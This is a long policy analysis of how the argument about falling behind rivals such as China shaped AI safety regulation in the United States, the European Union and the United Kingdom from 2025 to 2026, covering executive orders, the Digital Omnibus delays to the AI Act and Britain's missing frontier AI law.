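The order is about American dominance in AI, but it mentions neither China nor any other rival. The threats it identifies are "barriers to American AI innovation" and AI systems with "engineered social agendas". It lists national security third among its aims, after human flourishing and economic competitiveness. A White House fact sheet issued the same day stated the argument more directly, calling the Biden requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership in the lines that Abiri quotes.

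It is hard to say how much of the change came from fear of China. Republicans had already promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump would probably have revoked it for those reasons even if China had had no AI industry.

The review also did less than its wording suggests. Apart from the reporting duty, much of the agencies' work under Biden was guidance for the government's own use of AI. Trump told the budget office to rewrite two of its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, but the replacements, issued in April 2025, still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems and assess their effects before using them.

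Vice President JD Vance made the argument at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and he cautioned allies against partnering with them. His warning about regulation was mostly about growth rather than security, and he did not explain how a European safety rule would strengthen an authoritarian army. The speech changed no American obligations, because almost no federal ones remained by then.

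### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked for

In March 2025 the leading AI companies sent the White House their suggestions for the AI Action Plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wrote about competition with other countries. Abiri reads them as making the same argument, but their requests differed a good deal.

OpenAI made the fullest version of the argument. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for protection from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Under its proposal, developers would get relief from state rules if they joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government, in which they would share what they knew about security and submit models for testing. OpenAI also used China to support a request unrelated to safety, the freedom to train models on copyrighted work.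 It argued that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not.

Google asked for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". It wanted one national framework focused on national security, and argued against holding developers responsible for what their customers did with a model. It also complained that Biden's limits on advanced chip exports put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies.

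Anthropic asked for tighter chip limits. It did not seek pre-emption, and it wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and get better at testing models. It also asked for fewer barriers to deployment, which is why Abiri places it with the deregulators, but it seems to have meant mainly the procurement barriers that keep federal agencies from using AI. Anthropic also warned that a shortage of electricity might force developers to move overseas.

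Only OpenAI and Google made the falling-behind argument as this report defines it, and both used it against state laws. Anthropic accepted the argument's first premise but used it to ask for chip controls, power stations and more government testing.

### From a Senate hearing to a ten-year ban

On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Announcing it, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, also wanted the United States to win. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two years earlier he had told another Senate committee that the government should license powerful models.

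Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed H.R. 1, Trump's tax and spending bill, with a clause that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decisions.

The race with China was a weak argument for the moratorium. Supporters could reasonably argue that different testing laws in each of 50 states would slow developers down, and that Congress should replace them with a single law, but the moratorium included no federal rule to replace them. It also covered far more than frontier models. It could have suspended laws on how landlords use software to screen tenants, or on AI in hiring, and it's hard to see how suspending either would help the United States stay ahead of the Chinese military. No state had yet enacted a safety law aimed specifically at frontier models, so the moratorium would mainly have prevented delays that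 its supporters expected from future laws.

The House vote also shows little about what most members thought of the argument. The bill passed by a single vote and was mostly about taxes, health care and the border. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the AI clause was there and would have opposed the bill if she had. The vote does show that House leaders and the committee that wrote the clause found the argument persuasive, or useful.

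Budget bills in the Senate have to be about money, so Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband funds. The Senate removed it 99 to 1. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from *federal* regulations, renewable for up to ten years in all. He presented it as the first part of a plan to strengthen American leadership in AI. Applicants would have to explain what harm the waiver might cause and how they would limit it. The bill is closer to the modest form of the argument, since officials would consider one rule and one product at a time instead of suspending a whole field of law.

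Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to get pre-emption through Congress by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but failed. By June 2026 all that remained of the proposal was the draft bill with a three-year limit. The industry was still linking pre-emption to security that month. In *Response to WH Executive Order*, Caleb Max, who runs the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, said that frontier AI was central to competitiveness and national security, then immediately asked Congress to end the "conflicting patchwork of state AI laws".

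### The Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The official summary, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, states that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits. On this view, winning depends on how many people and companies around the world build on American technology, and only partly on the quality of the best American model. A rule that delayed one powerful model by a month would therefore matter less than one that kept ordinary firms from using AI at all.

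Most of the plan is about building data centres, training workers and exporting American AI. On regulation, it directed agencies to identify rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funding. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to review investigations begun under Biden to check whether they rested on theories of liability that unduly burdened AI.

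The plan also contained more safety policy than its title suggests. It supported research into how models work and how to control them, and called for the government to be at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks. It would also require researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. This requirement falls on laboratories, not AI developers, and the administration evidently did not think it would make America lose the race. The plan itself did not remove any duties on frontier developers, since Trump had already revoked the main one.

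### The AI Safety Institute loses the word "safety"

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the announcement, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

The centre's remit also changed, though less than its name. It would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for abilities that might help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would now also examine foreign AI, including for hidden back doors, and in September 2025 it published an unflattering evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Its other new task was to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.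 The falling-behind argument is most visible in this task, which meant that an office founded to study the dangers of AI would help resist other countries' rules on it.

The institute never had the power to compel companies, so renaming it didn't loosen any safety obligation. It became more important in 2026 because there was no federal requirement to test, and voluntary testing was most of what the government had. But its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026).

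By the autumn the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

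In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described an informal version of the arrangement, in which the centre's officials had been reporting to a White House office, and said that it raised concerns about their independence. A tester who finds that a leading American model is dangerous may have to report it to people whose main instruction is to protect the country's lead. But officials close to the president can get a company's attention faster than a small office in Commerce can. Whether the move weakens testing depends on what happens the first time a model does badly.

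### The order against state laws

With pre-emption stuck in Congress, Trump tried to get some of the same effect through an executive order. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which contains almost the full argument. According to the order, the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and to win it American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order treats state regulation as an obstacle that the federal government must check.

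The order gave several agencies work to do:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. (Cruz's idea from the summer had survived.)
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws while it received the money.
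- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national standard for what developers disclose about their models, which would override conflicting state laws.
- Two of Trump's advisers had to draft a pre-emption law for Congress, leaving alone the states' laws on child safety, on most matters to do with data centres, and on their own use of AI.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the duties in state AI laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or the state agreed to drop them. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified California as the state with the most to lose, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

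The order's specific complaints are weaker than its opening, because none of them directly concerns the security of the United States. The order says that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, "particularly for start-ups". That may well be true, but the American lead over China depends mainly on a handful of very large companies that can afford lawyers. The order also says that state laws force "ideological bias" into models, and gives as its example Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the Justice Department later joined xAI in challenging. Its third complaint, that states sometimes regulate beyond their borders, is a constitutional one. The order uses the race with China to make these complaints urgent, but a business lobby or a conservative lawyer could have made them anyway.

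State frontier safety laws could still be targeted. The Commerce Department had to identify laws that might force developers to "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the Constitution, and frontier safety laws tend to require reporting. The planned federal disclosure standard would have overridden stronger state duties if it was weak, but a serious standard would have created the first federal reporting duty since Trump revoked Biden's.

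### 2026: oversight by invitation

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the executive order of 2 June 2026 a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach. The order responded to a danger that was new for his administration, an American model that is very good at breaking into computers. According to Roll Call (2026), the order acknowledges that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations". Its opening lines still express a fear of falling behind, along with a fear of what the leading models can do.

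Agencies had to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws that AI uncovers. Developers of covered models may then offer the government early access and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who see the model next. A&O Shearman, another law firm, points out that the order has no criteria for choosing those partners. Since only hacking ability counts, a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme even if its abilities in biology were alarming.

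Companies took part, and by October the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

Trump held to the argument in September even after the industry stopped making it for him. On 12 September Dario Amodei said that AI companies should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported Trump's response the next day. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for the worry and said he wanted to keep the lead "because whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted some safety measures, but said that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat". Later that month Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".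 *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the voluntary accord whose first deadlines fell in December. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called this "self-policing" and "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these steps. However, the accord suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

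Trump also said that day that the United States could not stifle AI because "we're leading by a lot". Asked about working with China, with which he had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, he replied, "Why would I want to do anything?" This is an odd form of the argument, because a rule that delays AI development by a few weeks won't put a country with a large lead behind. The larger the lead, the less risky it is to add safeguards. Trump seems to treat any narrowing of the lead as a loss, and on that view both being ahead and being behind are reasons not to regulate.

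One defence of this, which Trump has not offered, is the "dominance doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025). It holds that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the country with the best systems will improve them fastest, and even a small lead will widen until nobody can catch up. The leader could then develop weapons and cyberattacks that leave its rivals defenceless, perhaps even the nuclear powers. On this view, every week matters, however far ahead a country is. But the doctrine also assumes that people can keep control of such systems. Someone who expects the same runaway progress but doubts that assumption has a strong reason to slow down, and the paper describes that camp too.

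After his meeting with the companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads its work as the new "AI czar". One of its chairs, Scott Kupor, told Curi that it had 120 days and firm orders not to let innovation be "bottlenecked" and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path. He argued against fixed legislation because it could be obsolete immediately. That objection, like the one in Chinese state media that April, would apply even in a country with no rivals.

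Curi describes an administration split over AI oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have quietly encouraged some of it, while David Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, are wary. Kupor insists that there is "no daylight" between any of them and the president on the need to win. He is probably right, but that agreement hasn't settled what they should do about testing.

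### Whose interest the argument serves

Abiri thinks the argument survives because it suits the people who make it, whether or not it is true. It spares companies from oversight and gives politicians a simple story. Some of his best evidence comes from 2018, before there was any serious proposal to regulate frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg brought notes to a Senate hearing that year in case someone suggested breaking up Facebook. His prepared answer was that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. The same reasoning has since been used against state AI bills, and OpenAI has used it against copyright claims. When an industry uses one argument against every rule it dislikes, it is reasonable to suspect that it opposes those rules for other reasons.

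The order that Trump called off in May 2026 raises the same suspicion. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, relays reports that he changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. His stated reason, the lead over China, may still be the real one, since the callers may have persuaded him with an argument about China that they sincerely believed and that was also convenient for them.

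The reply to Abiri is that an interested party can be right. Breaking up Facebook might have helped its Chinese competitors, even though Zuckerberg also stood to lose from it. AI companies know better than most outsiders how long a test takes and what it costs, so ignoring them because they have a stake would lose useful information. Their interests also differ. Anthropic and Google build competing models and asked for opposite policies on chips. The executives on the 2021 commission had as much to gain from the China argument as anyone, but they used it to ask for public money rather than lighter rules.

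By September 2026, opponents of a slowdown were the ones making the accusation of self-interest. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that when Amodei, Altman and others called for a slowdown, Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. This accusation also has some merit. Sacks and Michael worry, in Curi's account, that a slowdown or new rules would protect the leading companies from competition, and compliance costs that OpenAI would barely notice could put a start-up out of business. But a company's self-interest doesn't refute its claims, whether it opposes rules or asks for them, and it doesn't show whether the rules are good.

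A company's stake in the outcome is a reason to ask it for evidence. A company that calls state laws a threat to national security, as OpenAI did, could publish how many weeks a particular law delayed its last release and what the release would have cost without that law.

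## European Union and United Kingdom: dependence on foreign AI as the danger

The European Union and the United Kingdom already trail the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. European banks, hospitals and ministries often use these models through American cloud services that run on American-designed chips. Officials in Brussels and London fear that a foreign company or government could withdraw those services, raise their price, spy through them, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute.

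This changes premise 1 of the falling-behind argument to the claim that relying on foreign AI is a serious and lasting loss of security. Premise 2, the claim about what safety obligations do, can then take two forms. Some people say that safety obligations keep European developers too small to replace foreign suppliers, so governments should loosen the obligations to gain independence. Others say that the obligations will drive foreign suppliers away, so governments should loosen them to keep access. EU officials lean towards the case for independence and British ministers towards the case for access. The two aims can conflict, because a rule that annoys American companies puts access at risk but might create an opportunity for independence.

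Premise 3, that rivals won't accept similar limits, is weaker here. An American developer that sells a model in Europe has to follow European law, just as a French developer does. But the American company has a large home market where it can grow before it deals with European rules, while a French start-up usually has to follow them from its first customer.

### What a foreign supplier can take away

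The US government has already shown that it can restrict the supply of technology to Europe. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export limits that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. Trump cancelled the limits before companies had to comply. That May, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Neither dispute was about AI safety rules, and a looser European law would not have exempted the 17 countries from the chip caps.

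Losing access to foreign AI could weaken Britain's cyber defences. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in October 2026 that two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software across 18 departments (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He did not name the models, but Britain has no frontier developer without a foreign parent company. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it. If an American company or the American government cut off access, those departments would have to look for vulnerabilities with weaker tools, while attackers might still have the stronger ones.

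So premise 1 is fairly strong in its dependence version. The weak point is the connection between dependence and safety obligations.

### Draghi's report and the plans that followed

The most influential European text on the subject is *The future of European competitiveness*, a report that Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, wrote for the European Commission in September 2024. Draghi wanted the EU to close its innovation gap with the United States and China, cut carbon emissions without losing industry, and reduce its dependence on others. He estimated that the EU relied on foreign countries for more than 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

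His complaints about regulation are mostly in the parts of the report on innovation and growth. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that such rules burden small companies the most. He also criticized overlaps between the AI Act (the EU's main law on AI) and the EU's data protection law.

His security recommendations were mostly about spending and buying. He said Europe should make more chips, secure supplies of minerals and buy weapons jointly. He thought it was too late for Europe to build full rivals to the big American cloud companies, but he wanted a domestic industry able to handle sensitive government data. None of these measures requires the EU to loosen a safety obligation.

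Draghi linked growth to security, warning that if Europe doesn't become more productive, it won't be able to pay for its ambitions, including its independence. A safety rule that slows companies down could therefore weaken European security by lowering productivity, tax revenue and defence budgets. But almost any cost to business, such as a packaging rule, would do the same, so this link gives no special reason to relax AI safety rules first.

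The Commission treated dependence and regulation separately in its Competitiveness Compass of January 2025, a five-year plan based on Draghi's report. One of the plan's three main parts covers dependence and security, and proposes trade agreements, joint purchasing of raw materials and a preference for European suppliers in some public contracts. Simpler regulation is among the measures meant to help the whole economy, and the Commission promised to cut reporting burdens by at least 25 percent for companies and 35 percent for small companies.

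In April 2025 the Commission followed with the AI Continent Action Plan, which was mainly about building computing infrastructure. It proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and a law to help triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission also warned that relying on foreign computing infrastructure could endanger economic security. It did not yet propose delaying any part of the AI Act, but it offered companies a help desk and promised to look for ways to simplify compliance.

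### The AI Liability Directive

By then the EU had given up one planned safety obligation. In September 2022 the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. Victims often can't show how a system produced a harmful result, because the company holds the evidence. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

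On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme. JD Vance attacked European regulation in a speech in Paris the same day, and many people connected the two events. But the Commission prepares its work programme over weeks or months, so the speech can't have caused the withdrawal, though earlier American pressure might have contributed. The Commission made the withdrawal final that October.

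The Commission's official reason was that it expected no agreement among the governments and the European Parliament. That was plausible, since several governments had never liked the proposal and businesses had lobbied against it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that Washington was behind the decision and said Europe was cutting rules for its own competitiveness. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was guiding the directive through Parliament, blamed lobbying by large technology companies.

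Nobody in the Commission claimed that the directive would make Europe more dependent on foreign AI. Such a claim would have been hard to defend, because the directive would have made evidence just as much easier to get for Europeans injured by an American company's product as for those injured by a European company's. The EU kept a separate reform of product liability, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes companies pay for injuries, property damage and lost data even where nobody proves negligence, but it doesn't cover discrimination, which the abandoned directive could have helped with.

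### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes testing, documentation and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring or border control, or because it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

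The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, was the AI part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to technology laws. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start. The EU had separated the AI changes from the rest of the package to meet that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The proposed changes to data protection and other laws were still under negotiation.

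| Obligation | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Similar duties under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
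| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale; unchanged for new ones |
| Making sure that staff understand AI | 2 February 2025 | Weaker duty from 27 July 2026 |
| Governments open "sandboxes" where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
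| General-purpose models, including frontier models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Delaying the rules for high-risk systems also exempts more systems from them, because a system already on sale when the rules begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The Omnibus confirmed that this exemption covers later copies of the same model. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 can therefore go on selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. If the system is intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

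Other changes narrowed the obligations. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The Commission may also waive particular requirements where another product law gives equal protection. Companies somewhat too large to count as small businesses now get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of it.

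The Commission got only part of what it proposed. Under its proposal, the high-risk rules would have started after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability, and adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. The Commission also wanted to move the staff-training duty from companies to governments, and to stop requiring companies to register systems that were used in high-risk fields but that the companies judged not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept both duties for companies, but weakened the training duty and shortened the registration form.

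They also gave the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, more power over products built on those models. When the same corporate group makes both the model and the product, the AI Office, rather than national regulators, now generally supervises the product. It can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. Most of the large companies that make both are American.

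### Why did the EU delay the high-risk rules?

EU lawmakers give their reasons for a law in numbered opening paragraphs called recitals. In the Omnibus, they cite late technical standards, the slow creation of national regulators and higher-than-expected costs. One recital mentions competitiveness and innovation, but none mentions dependence on foreign AI or national security. The European Commission had begun its explanation of the proposal with competitiveness and lighter regulatory burdens, which is Draghi's argument about growth.

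The late standards were a real problem. A standard turns a vague legal duty, such as managing risk, into steps engineers can follow, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, shows how late the standards were. The Commission asked for them in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, two months after most of the high-risk rules would have started. Companies could have complied without standards, but many, especially small ones, would have had to pay lawyers to guess what the law meant.

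Standards can't fully explain the Commission's change of position, because in early July 2025, after the first missed deadline, a Commission spokesman still insisted there would be no pause. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had just asked for a two-year pause. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks. By November the Commission had changed its mind.

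The standards bodies had missed their second deadline in the meantime, which may have been enough by itself, but there was also American pressure. In August, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. The *Financial Times* reported in November that the Commission was considering a pause under pressure from those companies and the American government. The Commission has always denied that it makes technology law to suit Washington.

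If American pressure contributed, dependence on the United States helped weaken a European safety law. That still would not mean that the falling-behind argument weakened the law, because in that case Brussels gave way out of a need for American trade and military support, whether or not anyone there believed that the high-risk rules endangered Europe.

The content of the Omnibus doesn't suggest much worry about dependence either. A law meant to help create a European rival to OpenAI would probably have started by easing the duties on general-purpose models, but the Omnibus left their dates and main requirements alone. It delayed rules on uses such as software that ranks job applicants. Looser rules there might help a German employer adopt AI sooner, but the system could well be American, which would make Europe more dependent.

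It also couldn't have done much for Europe's armed forces. The AI Act has never applied to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. A company building drones for an army doesn't have to follow the high-risk rules, but it does if it sells the same system to a civilian police force. An army may also want a commercial model that the Act covers, so the law can still hinder defence indirectly.

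Most likely, unfinished standards made some delay almost unavoidable, and worries about cost and competitiveness led the EU to narrow the rules as well. Dependence was a background concern, since Draghi had made it one of three reasons for Europe to change course. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presented the final vote as help for companies trying to comply.

Some critics objected that the Omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. She is too dismissive of a delay that will exempt many systems for years, but she is right that most of the requirements remain. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

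### Britain's missing law

The British government had much less regulation to loosen, because it had imposed hardly any safety obligations specifically on AI developers. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply within their own fields. The government did not propose a new law, arguing mainly on grounds of economic growth that rigid requirements could hold back innovation.

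Sunak took the dangers of frontier models seriously. In November 2023 he held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks. He also set up the AI Safety Institute to test the most powerful models. Leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but no law required it. Sunak said he was in no rush to regulate a technology that nobody fully understood.

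Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers, but the government never introduced the bill.

In January 2025 the British government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the investor Matt Clifford, and agreed to act on all 50 of his recommendations. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He recommended a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and a new government unit to support British AI companies. He argued that having companies at the frontier would bring Britain economic benefits and influence over the values and safety of future AI. His argument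 against dependence was more about prosperity and influence than defence.

Clifford praised Britain's light regulation as an advantage over places with stricter rules and wanted to preserve it. He also wanted the government to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it".

Britain looked as though it was following Trump on 11 February 2025, when it joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 other countries and organisations signed. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Ministers may also have wanted to please Washington. But the statement imposed no duties on anyone, so refusing to sign it didn't loosen any regulation.

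Three days later Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name narrowed the institute's stated purpose, but Kyle promised its work wouldn't change, and it kept studying how AI systems might escape human control. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million international fund for research on that and related problems. Unlike its American counterpart, which was renamed four months later, the British institute received no orders to resist other countries' rules.

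*The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June they put it off until at least the next session of Parliament, saying they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Copyright was itself a serious obstacle, because musicians, writers and publishers were fighting the government over the use of their work to train AI.

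By late 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, the UK still had no law on frontier models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of any duty to report incidents and of any power to stop a dangerous release. The AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical specialists and an international reputation, but it wasn't a regulator and depended on companies' willingness to let it see their models.

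The UK government kept changing its emphasis. In September a spokesperson admitted that existing rules might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and added that no country could deal with these challenges alone. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), Breese described a government that wanted to lead on AI regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

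On 19 October the government did propose one piece of AI legislation, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it goes much further. She says that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier", wherever it was based, and the government could then inspect it, make it test its models and punish it for refusing. On her reading, Britain could gain the power to require testing of some frontier models without passing a frontier AI law.

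### Losing access

Smith objects to the amendment because Britain depends on American and Chinese models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. She blames "regulatory friction". But Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act, so the 7 percent wasn't due to a British law on frontier models. Data protection law may account for some of it, and companies may launch first in their largest markets.

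On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the clearest British case for putting access first. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law on frontier AI, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Reynolds also said that much of the race was between the United States and China. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

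Constantin relays a report in *The Guardian* that officials also feared a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. The sooner British officials learn of such capabilities, the more time they have to warn banks and hospitals.

The fear has some basis, even though the companies already let the institute test their models voluntarily. They seem unlikely to abandon a market of nearly 70 million people just because the law requires what they already do, but a legal duty would usually also bring penalties, and perhaps a power to block a release. British law could also directly control only what companies offer in Britain. A developer could release its model in America first and still obey the law by giving it to the institute shortly before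 the British launch, so Britain would find out what the model could do weeks after everyone else.

The American government might encourage this by putting pressure on any company that gave a British regulator a veto.

Relying on goodwill is risky too. In October Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with the companies and the American government to "retain" the institute's access to models before their release. It succeeded, and the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But access isn't secure if a country has to negotiate to keep it. A company could end a voluntary arrangement just when it had something embarrassing to hide.

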